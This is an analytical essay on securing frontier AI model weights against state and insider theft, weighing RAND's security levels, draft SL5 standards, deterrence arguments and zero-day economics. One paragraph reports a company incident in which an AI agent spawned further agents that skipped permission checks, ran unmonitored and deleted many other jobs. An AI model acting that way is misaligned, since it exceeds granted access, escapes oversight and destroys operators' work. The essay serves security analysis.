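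Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including caps on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The first two date from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 measures against non-state attackers. In the public version of the August report, the company blacked out the caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Withholding these details from thieves is sensible, but it also prevents everyone else from judging how complete the controls are.

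Other developers have also made commitments, some more precise than others. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protections a developer intends to use as its models improve. RAND reviewed early frameworks, including OpenAI's, in 2024 and found that they often identified the attackers a model should be safe from but had no concrete plan of security measures. In a cybersecurity plan of April 2026, OpenAI argued for broad access to advanced AI and for a defence involving everyone from government agencies to software providers. That could remove many of the ordinary weaknesses that thieves rely on, but it differs from a commitment to protect the company's own weights by a set date.

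### Ordinary weaknesses first

RAND's own advice is close to the weaker version. It recommends that a company have mature, working versions of one level's measures before it invests heavily in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) describes an open letter of August 2026 with a similar message. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies urged leaders to prioritise defence against AI-enabled hacking and to fix existing weaknesses. They were addressing organisations in general, not makers of frontier models in particular.

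Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, gives the clearest example of a developer acting on this view. In it, Anthropic argues that security depends on the weakest link, and therefore on getting "a large number of small things right". The company aims to complete a strong majority of these improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it moved staff and money to this work from a project on isolated research networks, and postponed that project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September. It expected the small improvements to do more for safety, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

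Two incidents help explain that choice. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic cut off the access the day it received the tip, and the contractors did not reach any weights.

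In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and no monitoring covered any of them. Anthropic's staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. A company that can miss such activity has good reason to fix its monitoring before it works on protecting against attacks that use radio signals from its chips.

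Tighter security also hinders research. At SL4, RAND expects a company to give up significantly more productivity and convenience than at the levels below, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the *Financial Times* story, also warns that tighter security could hurt the two companies badly. A developer that slows its research may lose its lead to a rival with worse security. Researchers who find the rules unbearable may also work around them, which would leave the weights less safe than milder rules that everyone follows.

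But it is risky to take security measures strictly in order when some are slow. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. RAND accounts for this by advising a company that needs several security levels quickly to start on the slow measures while it is still working on the basic ones.

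Anthropic and War on the Rocks both believe that time is short, but War on the Rocks concluded that the slow work should start now, while Anthropic concluded in May that it should prioritize work it could finish. Anthropic's later progress gives some support to doing both. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mostly to measure how much they reduced productivity, and it planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

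Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before its deadline for the ordinary security improvements. If it put off defences against states until those improvements were done, it might develop the models most worth stealing before it had those defences.

### When the easy routes close

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to be fully at SL3, so nobody has yet tried strong conventional security at a leading developer. If a state stole weights from one of them, supporters of this view could reply that the measures weren't all in place. The absence of a known theft wouldn't support the view much either, because the same measures are missing and a theft might stay hidden.

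Present conditions may also make conventional security look stronger than it is. A state can gain some of a frontier model's abilities by distillation, without breaking in. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects weight theft to become more tempting as developers adopt stricter customer checks and defences against distillation, which make it harder to use a model's abilities without safeguards. It also expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

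If hardware keys and quick updates shut out phishing and old software flaws, a state might turn to an employee before it tried side channels such as leaked radio signals. RAND's experts scored bribery two points higher than side channels for both classes of state operation. Those scores assume an average company, and SL3's insider programme and two-person approvals should lower the bribery scores. They would have to fall a great deal for the strong version of the view to hold, and Anthropic still lists sophisticated insiders among the attackers it doesn't claim to stop.

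## The view that advanced attacks are real and can be defended against

RAND's researchers think a company could stop most attacks by the strongest states after years of engineering and with government help, though they don't think SL3 would keep those states out. The SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security strategists at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, shares this view and has begun to write down what a company would need to build. There is much better evidence that advanced attacks happen than that anyone can stop them.

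### Why they take the attacks seriously

According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 attack vectors against real systems. Their victims include organisations with good reason to be careful, such as US intelligence agencies, American nuclear power plants and Iran's nuclear programme. This doesn't mean states have used every method on the list, or that anyone has used them all on AI companies. Microsoft, another of RAND's examples, had source code stolen in 2022 by Lapsus$, a criminal group.

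The strongest states have plenty of people for such work. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Wray was speaking to a congressional committee that decides the FBI's funding, so the number may be somewhat high. But an OC5 operation needs only about 1,000 people.

In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A state can buy the same products and spend years looking for flaws in them. But RAND left any measure that would need novel research or might prove impossible off its SL5 list. In its view, companies lack finished products more than scientific knowledge. This is harder to believe about one important item on the list, a secure module for running models.

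### The SL5 benchmark

RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes every measure from the four lower levels and adds 17 more. Under the most important one, a company has two options for where to keep the weights. The first is a network with no connection to the outside world, where several people must approve anything that leaves. RAND expects companies to train their models and do at least some of their research on this network.

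A completely isolated network can't answer customers' questions, so RAND's second option is a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and uses it on request but never gives it out. The AI version would hold the weights, run the model and return only its answers. It could also fine-tune the model, with limits built into the hardware to prevent anyone from working out the weights from the results.

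RAND's precedent is the system that certifies the identity of websites. The organisations at the top of that system have to guard their private keys closely while serving the whole web. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the intruders who forged DigiNotar's certificates could use its keys without stealing them, and RAND says its module wouldn't prevent misuse through legitimate channels either. Limiting intruders to querying a model would still be a big improvement over letting them steal its weights, because they would lose the model when the company cut off their access.

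In 2024 RAND knew of no module of this kind. An ordinary HSM protects a few keys, whereas a frontier model is far larger and runs on many chips that must exchange data quickly. RAND left open how the modules would synchronise weights during training and how much freedom researchers would have to change the model. It also specified a casing that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices that has only four levels. This is probably a mistake, but it leaves unclear how strong the casing must be. Two years later, the experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* still ranked designing and building such a module among the ten most important tasks in the field.

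The remaining measures cover hardware, suppliers and the site. Engineers formally verify the hardware that protects the weights, proving mathematically that its design meets its specification. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and buys hardware only from suppliers that well-informed bodies, such as national security agencies, have vetted. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect the isolated network's devices about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables.

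Some of these rules would be painful for a business. If staff lose a key, the data it protects are permanently lost, because the company keeps no other way to access them. If the isolated network breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even when a critical service has stopped.

### The 2026 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned part of this benchmark into detailed requirements. Its six authors work for the SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025. About 100 people take part in the task force's technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security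 Agency (NSA), but being named there doesn't mean that someone endorses the draft or that their employer plans to follow it.

The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve certain commands. Thiergart and colleagues wrote an overlay, which keeps the catalogue's wording for each control and adds instructions for SL5. For two-person approval, the catalogue lets each organisation decide which commands to include. The overlay emphasises operations involving the weights or their keys. For operations involving the weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Many security teams already use the catalogue, so they can easily see what SL5 would add.

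The first version covers 43 controls, and IST says that SL5 needs many more. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest. A company can't quickly turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one, and it can't influence a chip's security features once the chip maker has sent the design to the factory. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's web page, gives three to six months. IST also thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

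This expectation explains much of the design. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to fully automating its research, and whose best model is worth more for that research than for sales. They therefore give the SL5 network no outside connections. Inside it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with a hard cap on outgoing data. Only code that someone has tested and signed can run there. AI models can still write and run their own experiments, but only elsewhere on the isolated network.

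This design avoids the problem that RAND's secure module was supposed to solve. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) had asked whether a company could keep running models at all at SL5. The draft answers this only for internal use, since customers can't reach a model on an isolated network. To sell access to the same model, a company would have to keep another copy under weaker protection, and a thief would target that copy.

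Thiergart and colleagues name three big open questions. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect training data or other inputs that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The third is whether a long-distance link between two sites can ever be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can't, companies would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

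An appendix adds practical doubts. Suitable AI chips may not be available in time, and privacy laws in states such as California may limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and it is unclear how much that certification would be worth compared with government accreditation.

### Proposals for secure data centres

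Several US organisations have proposed ways to get secure facilities built, and they differ most on how much the government should do. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House. Government departments would first pay for small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. They would then lead the construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

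The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, suggests a smaller first step. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, mainly recommends a security standard that starts with today's best practice and becomes stricter in phases until it covers state attackers. Governments could require it when they buy computing services or license exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and investors. IAPS also wants governments to fund research on neglected defences, collect reports of break-ins and near misses, and move the supply of key components out of China.

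*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that the standards companies already use fall short. The usual defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but a training cluster also moves enormous amounts of data between machines inside the building, often too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. Existing standards also give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training so that work can resume after a fault. Checkpoints are portable, so a thief who can't reach the finished weights may settle for a recent one.

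For now, FAI advises starting from the strictest set of controls in NIST's catalogue and adding an overlay for AI, which is close to what the Task Force did. NIST (2026) assumed only the middle set in a draft outline of its own overlay for predictive AI. That outline is for organisations that use AI systems. The lower starting point is reasonable for them because their systems are less tempting targets than a frontier developer's weights, but it would be a poor guide for OpenAI or Anthropic.

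NIST has also drafted a publication on AI data centres, SP 800-239. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. It covers the computing environment, including access, storage and management, while NIST left buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related initiative. These are mostly the areas where the Task Force began, so the two drafts complement each other. Wiley Rein expects that the final version may end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

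A voluntary standard doesn't give companies a reason to pay for SL5. Nevo argues that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. IAPS also expects private firms to invest too little. But governments could later require companies to meet the standard, and without one they would have trouble checking whether a subsidised data centre was secure.

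These proposals agree on a lot, partly because the same people worked on several of them. Nevo led the RAND survey and was a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS proposal and also worked on *AI Security Priorities*. Security chiefs thanked in the RAND survey also appear in the SL5 standard. The proposals' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

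### How eight layers multiply

RAND recommends two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if attackers completely defeated all the others. RAND recommends this many because the strongest states can produce new zero-days quickly, and a company has to expect some of its defences to fail.

Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of beating each of eight independent layers. The chance of beating all eight is

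0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

The effect depends heavily on the strength of each layer:

| Attacker's chance against each layer | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

RAND's definition of SL5 requires the defences to stop a top-priority operation more than half the time. Eight independent layers would meet that requirement even if the attacker could beat each one 91% of the time, because the attacker would get through all eight only about 47% of the time (0.91⁸). SL5 could therefore work even if a top state can defeat almost any single defence.

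But this only holds if the layers really are independent. If all eight rely on the same component, and the attacker can break that component 80% of the time, the chance of getting through everything goes back up to 80%. A small risk of a shared flaw also does a lot of damage. With a 10% chance that the attacker has one flaw that opens every layer, the total becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.25, or 25%.

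Adding more layers can never bring this below 10%.

The calculation also assumes that every route to the weights passes through all eight layers. A bribed technician inside the data centre is already past the fence and the firewall. If only three layers remain, the technician's chance of reaching the weights is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### What makes layers independent

Buying from different suppliers helps. Where a link joins two sites, Thiergart and colleagues require the data to pass through at least two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer, so a flaw in one maker's device isn't enough to read the data. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". The protection is weaker if both makers use the same chip or third-party software, so a company has to check what is inside the devices as well as who made them.

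This approach is hard to apply to AI chips because so few companies make them. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a variety of suppliers only where feasible, and for extra precautions elsewhere. Another way to get independence is to use defences that work on different principles. For example, a cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights out in a reasonable time stays slow even if an attacker controls all the software.

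The layers also need separate controls. FAI warns that an attacker who gets into the management network, which staff use to start, update and repair machines remotely, can spread across a whole cluster. If a company built eight good layers but let the same few administrators update all of them over that network, an attacker who took over one administrator's account might effectively face only one layer.

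However, NIST warns in its catalogue that a mix of technologies adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that complex systems give attackers more to attack, and that SL5 will require radically simpler ones. It is hard to make a system much simpler while adding eight different kinds of protection. RAND leaves it to each security team to decide what the eight layers should be, so outsiders can't yet judge whether anyone can do both.

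RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. This works well for finding weak layers but less well for finding flaws the layers share, because eight separate tests can all miss the same unknown weakness.

### Cost, speed and the lack of testing

Tens of billions of dollars is a lot to spend on security, but American companies already plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. If they invested $300 billion in a year, a $30 billion programme would equal a tenth of that. IAPS adds that security is cheaper to build in from the start than to add later, which is a reason to act while so many data centres are under construction. These replies are good on construction costs but less complete on running costs, such as the expensive computing time that FAI says a company loses when it stops a cluster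 to contain a break-in.

Protecting the weights without slowing AI companies down is harder. Thiergart said in 2025 that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many people who aren't US citizens. Strict limits on who may know what would hurt productivity too much, and few top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The Task Force's draft tries to address these problems by replacing government clearances with five levels of private vetting and allowing offices in places such as San Francisco to join the isolated network. But some engineers might not want to work in such an office either, because it would be a shielded room, normally without windows, where phones and other wireless devices are forbidden and nobody may be alone.

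Nevo replies to the speed objection that the country should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, since having the option doesn't slow anyone down. This is a good argument for starting the preparations, but a company that switched to SL5 would still have to work more slowly, possibly while its rivals did not. The switch is also allowed to take six months, and a state that steals the weights before it is finished keeps them. A company would therefore need to decide at least six months before it had a model that required SL5.

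The lack of testing is the most serious weakness, since nobody has yet built an SL5 system, let alone defended one against a state. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA try to break into important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and employees' credentials. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-level testing of this kind second for cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. The advice still seems sound, because without realistic attacks a company can only guess how strong its defenses are.

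Such tests could expose a weak system quickly but would take years to show that a system was secure. If attackers had a 25% chance of success in each exercise, a system would survive ten in a row only about 6% of the time, but ten quarterly exercises take two and a half years. A real OC5 operation could also prepare for longer than the testers. IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so the agencies' help wouldn't guarantee success.

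Thiergart also makes the more modest claim that defenders can certainly make attacks much more expensive. This would help even if SL5 failed to stop every attempt, because each OC5 operation a state has to use on one AI company is one it can't use on another target.

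## The view that no defence holds against a top-priority state operation

Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't report how many experts held this view or why. But its findings supply much of the case for it, and at least one critic has publicly defended a milder version.

### Many routes, constant use and no deadline

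A defender has to block every route to the weights because an attacker needs only one. RAND warns that attack methods from different categories often work as independent paths, so extra spending on software security does not stop an attacker from bribing a technician.

Take a company with 20 independent routes to its weights, each of which would hold 95% of the time against an attacker who tried them all. The chance that all 20 hold is

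0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To raise that to 80%, the company would need each route to hold about 98.9% of the time. Extra layers help the defender because an attacker must beat them all, but a growing company also adds routes whenever it hires staff or rents another data centre, and each new route gives the attacker another possible way in. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because routes often share obstacles, such as the encryption on the weights, and an attacker who tries 20 of them will probably set off an alarm somewhere.

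Commercial use makes weights harder to protect. A government can keep a secret document locked in a safe most of the time, but chips use a model's weights every time a customer asks a question. Neither RAND's benchmark nor the SL5 Task Force's draft yet shows how to protect a model while customers are using it.

The attacker also has no deadline. Every software update, new employee and new building is another chance for the defender to make a mistake. A stolen model becomes outdated within months, but an intruder who stays hidden inside a company can wait and take the next one.

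A company also cannot prepare specifically for a method that nobody outside an intelligence service has described. RAND assumes that such methods exist, especially among states, and nobody knows whether RAND's eight layers of security provide a large enough margin against them. Still, an attacker with a secret method has to reach the weights and get the data out, and some defences, such as a building with no outside cable, work even if the defender doesn't know the method.

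RAND also cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various types of American critical infrastructure. This is good evidence that present security rules don't keep states out, but nobody had built SL5, so the assessment provides little evidence about whether SL5 would.

### An argument about two years

Two commenters argued about this under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong forum post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model. One thought the post's plan neglected security and wanted roughly SL5, with an 80 to 90% chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. The other, jbash, who used to work in formal security, replied that neither RAND's measures nor any others would give an 80% chance of holding for two years, "short of just not creating the target".

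They were partly talking about different attackers. jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals, on a level with its own survival. The first commenter meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is roughly what OC5 means. jbash accepted that this was a smaller effort, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" against it for two years.

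The commenter's standard is demanding. If the risk is the same every month, an 80% chance of lasting two years allows a 0.9% chance of theft per month, and a 90% chance allows only 0.4%. The standard is also stricter than RAND's definition of SL5, which requires only that the system plausibly stop most top-priority operations. A defence that stopped 60% of them would meet RAND's definition but fail the commenter's test. People who agree on how well SL5 would work could therefore still disagree about whether it is good enough.

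jbash's other objection was about companies. They would never accept the isolation and the supplier rules, jbash predicted, even though those measures are needed. In jbash's experience, clients would ask for a high level of assurance, refuse the only measure that could provide it, and then install something much weaker and call it equivalent. jbash saw the beginnings of this in RAND's wording, which calls for strict limits on outside connections to a "completely isolated" network.

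Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks, which partly supports that prediction, though the company later built prototypes. jbash complained that RAND left out many standard spying techniques but didn't name any, so this complaint is harder to assess. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and planted employees, though RAND says the list isn't exhaustive.

Neither commenter had data to support a probability, since no state had attacked an SL5 system. But even the more optimistic one thought SL5 might soon be insufficient, because a state could make an unprecedented effort once AI was speeding up research that much. RAND defines OC5 operations as having budgets of up to $1 billion, but a state can spend more. A $10 billion operation would cost far less than American companies plan to spend on AI data centres. The case that no defence will hold therefore gets stronger as models become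 more valuable.

### When the attacker is the company's own government

RAND says its analysis understates how hard defence is for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. The pessimists are probably most clearly right about these companies.

A government doesn't need stealth to take weights from a company in its own country. It can send police to seize the data centre, whereas a foreign power would have to start a war to seize it by force. It can also order employees to hand over keys, and threaten the company's licences or its owners. Encryption doesn't help much if the people who hold the keys can go to prison for refusing to use them.

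Some governments have little need to steal weights from developers in their own country. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and must assist it at any time. A Chinese developer could therefore protect its weights from American spies and still be unable to withhold them from its own government.

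SL5 makes a company more dependent on its government, because security agencies would probably have to help it reach that level and might also test its defences. A government that vets the company's staff and tests its defences learns much of what it would need to break in. A system could therefore meet SL5 against China but offer little protection against the US government. Some people would want that, but anyone worried about abuse of power by the company's own government would have to rely on courts and laws, because engineering can't provide that protection.

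A company could divide its keys among staff in several countries so that no single government could force all of them to cooperate. But a government can still reach the chips that run the model, wherever they are.

### What people conclude from it

jbash leaned towards preparing for theft and reducing the harm it would do. RAND agrees that such planning matters, though it left the subject out of its survey. jbash wasn't hopeful about this either, because companies would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

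One option is to keep advanced chips from a rival, which would limit what it could do with stolen weights. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights* that weights alone teach a thief little about how to do AI research, and that a country such as Russia lacks the computing power to undercut OpenAI with a stolen model. But running a model for a few hackers or weapons designers takes far less computing power than serving millions of customers. An intruder might not need its own chips if it can secretly use the model on the company's machines. The first commenter in the LessWrong exchange also wanted protection against foreign states doing this, for example for weapons research.

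A more drastic answer is not to build a model that would be too dangerous in a rival's hands, or to build it and keep it off the market. But if only one company holds back, others will take its place. jbash similarly argues that sufficient security would effectively shut a leading company down, and a company with weaker security would take over its role. Governments could agree to stop together, but thezvi notes in the blog post *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that such agreements are hard to reach and that states may have no reliable way to check compliance.

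Others would rely on deterrence between states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025) summarises *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state seems close to controlling a superintelligence alone, its rivals sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres. This threat gives each state a reason not to seek sole control.

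Hendrycks calls security against superpowers "remarkably daunting", which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible. He would put security against terrorists and other non-state attackers first, because he thinks powerful states can deter one another but nobody can reliably deter terrorists. He says the more urgent target is "SL3 or SL4". These are very different goals on RAND's scale, because of the two, only SL4 is meant to stop ordinary state operations.

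MAIM is a poor substitute for guarding weights. It threatens states that try to dominate, but a state could steal a model and use it quietly. MAIM also depends on spying, because each side has to know how far the other has got. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to manage this, because American security probably won't be good enough to hide technical developments inside US projects. But as AI Frontiers observes, spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get there first.

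Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. According to thezvi, each state would have to believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, that they would act to stop it, and that their action would succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. thezvi also expects cyberattacks to become harder once defenders take security fully seriously and accept the trade-offs. If so, sabotage and theft would both become weaker threats, and the view that no defence holds would be somewhat less convincing.

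In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics and restate the paper's premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Other writers prefer to make attacks less decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without interrupting American progress.

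Theft might make the race between countries less intense. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model. It describes a stronger incentive to race only as a possible side effect of better security, and doesn't argue that better security would do more harm than good. Lawfare adds that weapons technology has historically spread fast among countries able to build it, and expects AI to spread faster. But a developer with a short lead has less time for safety testing, so easy theft could make the race more dangerous.

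### How much an imperfect defence is worth

The arguments for pessimism show that no company can rule out theft. RAND's interviewees made the stronger claim that no system could be a significant hurdle. A defence that stopped 40% of OC5 operations would fall short of SL5, but a state that had the resources for five such operations would succeed in three on average, instead of all five.

Intelligence agencies guard valuable secrets against the strongest states, with mixed results. RAND cites 2017 press reports of a damaging breach at the NSA and of WikiLeaks obtaining a trove of CIA hacking tools. Staff have to keep using hacking tools, as they do model weights, so the tools are a better comparison than archived documents.

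Yet states have also kept new attack methods secret for years or decades. These cases don't prove that the secrets were safe, because a rival service may have known some of them earlier and kept quiet. But while the public record can hide successful thefts, it also leaves out failed attempts that nobody announced, so it can make defence look worse than it is.

Delaying a theft is valuable even if it is likely to happen eventually. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, each leading the field for a year. Each month, a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the current model if security is weak and a 2% chance if it is strong.

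| | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a given model during its year in the lead | 72% | 22% |
| Average number of the five models stolen while they lead | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Chance of losing at least one of the five | 99.8% | 70% |

Pessimists are right that the strong defence will probably fail, given the 70% figure, but the company would also keep about four of its five models from the thief while they mattered most. The figures assume that each month is a fresh attempt, whereas an intruder who stayed inside the network could take several models in a row. They also fit a thief who wants a lead better than one who wants a weapon. Delaying a thief who wants a weapon helps only if others use the time, for instance to fix the software flaws that the model could find.

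Detecting a theft is also useful, even though the company can't undo it. The company can close the route before the thief takes the next model, and it can warn its government that a rival now has this one, which the government has to know before it can retaliate. Companies may not be getting much of this benefit yet, though, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go unnoticed for years.

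## Unknown flaws in software and encryption

Stockpiling zero-days is the disputed method closest to ordinary hacking. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know of or hasn't yet fixed. An attacker who knows of one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as letting a stranger run commands on a server. Hardly anyone doubts that states do this, but experts disagree about whether some states know of so many flaws that good software defences no longer keep them out.

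### Two flaws or fifty

RAND lists zero-days twice for this reason. In the first entry, the attacker finds or buys flaws one at a time, and crime syndicates score 4. The second entry, "direct access to zero-days at scale", describes a state that regularly learns of flaws before anyone has fixed them, and crime syndicates score only 2.

RAND compares an attacker who has two zero-days with one who has 50. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can work against the first, who may use up both flaws getting in. The second can use one flaw to attack the monitoring software and still have plenty left for the other layers.

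Suppose, for illustration, that nearly every company relies on the same 20 programs, and that each flaw the attacker knows of is equally likely to be in any of them. To reach the weights, the attacker needs a flaw in every program that blocks access to them.

| Programs in the way | Chance with 2 zero-days | Chance with 50 zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 85% |
| 5 | 0% | 66% |
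| 8 | 0% | 51% |

Adding a second program stops the attacker with two flaws almost every time, but even eight programs stop the attacker with 50 flaws only about half the time. This is a good reason to build at least one of the eight layers that RAND recommends for SL5 from something other than ordinary software.

The table overstates what an attacker could do, because defeating one product often takes more than one flaw. The hackers behind Operation Triangulation needed four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of Kaspersky's employees. If every target took four, a stock of 50 would be enough for only 12 complete attacks, and a stock of two wouldn't be enough for any.

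### The price of an exploit and the cost of using it again

Buyers pay between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single zero-day, depending on the product it affects, according to RAND. If an intelligence service pays $2.5 million for an exploit and uses it on 50 targets, the cost is $50,000 per target. A 51st target would require only some staff time and add to the risk of exposing the flaw. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, similarly spread the cost of an exploit across its clients. It developed one for Apple's iMessage that for years let all of them run spyware on any iPhone.

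How many flaws a state can hold depends on how many it gets each year and how long they last. RAND cites an earlier study of its own, from 2017, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding the same one. Roughly, then,

stock = flaws added per year × years each one lasts = 10 × 5 = 50.

Even at the top price, ten flaws a year would cost $25 million, less than 1% of the $3.7 billion or more that the US Department of Defense budgeted for cyber operations in 2020. So a leading cyber power can easily afford a stock of 50, if it can find sellers. Flaws that a service buys probably last less than five years, since the seller and perhaps other customers also know about them.

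Finding sellers is getting harder. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found that zero-day exploitation is becoming more difficult and expensive, and that contracts come in "feast-or-famine" cycles. A government that loses an exploit it bought may not find a similar one. This is the best reason to doubt that the marginal cost is as low as it looks. A service that can't replace an exploit will save it for targets that justify the risk, though a leading AI company could well be one of them.

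### How China and the United States get their flaws

A state with many security researchers can also learn of flaws by legally requiring people to report them. RAND describes a Chinese law under which anyone reporting a zero-day must tell the state before telling the company that makes the product. It also cites reports that China uses this information in active attacks. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to have access to most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists.

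That is a strong reason to believe in access at scale, but someone still has to turn a flaw reported to the state into a reliable exploit, and quickly, because the vendor will soon hear of it too. The law also doesn't give the state access to flaws that researchers keep to themselves.

China gets flaws from the market as well. According to DeSombre Bernsen, it has been turning the zero-day trade in East Asia into a source for its military and intelligence services since 2016, partly to keep the same flaws from the United States. Its domestic supply is much larger than the American one. The Chinese government outsources operations and uses short contracts. It also keeps using exploits after a fix is available, against targets that haven't installed the fix.

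The United States buys exploits mostly through large contractors and insists on very high accuracy and stealth, so it tends to buy fewer, more expensive ones. Middlemen add to the price, and much of the talent is foreign. The American approach may suit a careful operation against one AI company, while the Chinese one suits a state that wants to attack many companies and can tolerate some failures.

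US agencies don't disclose every flaw they find. Officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process favours secrecy. The existence of the process shows that the government finds enough flaws to need a routine for them, but not how many it keeps.

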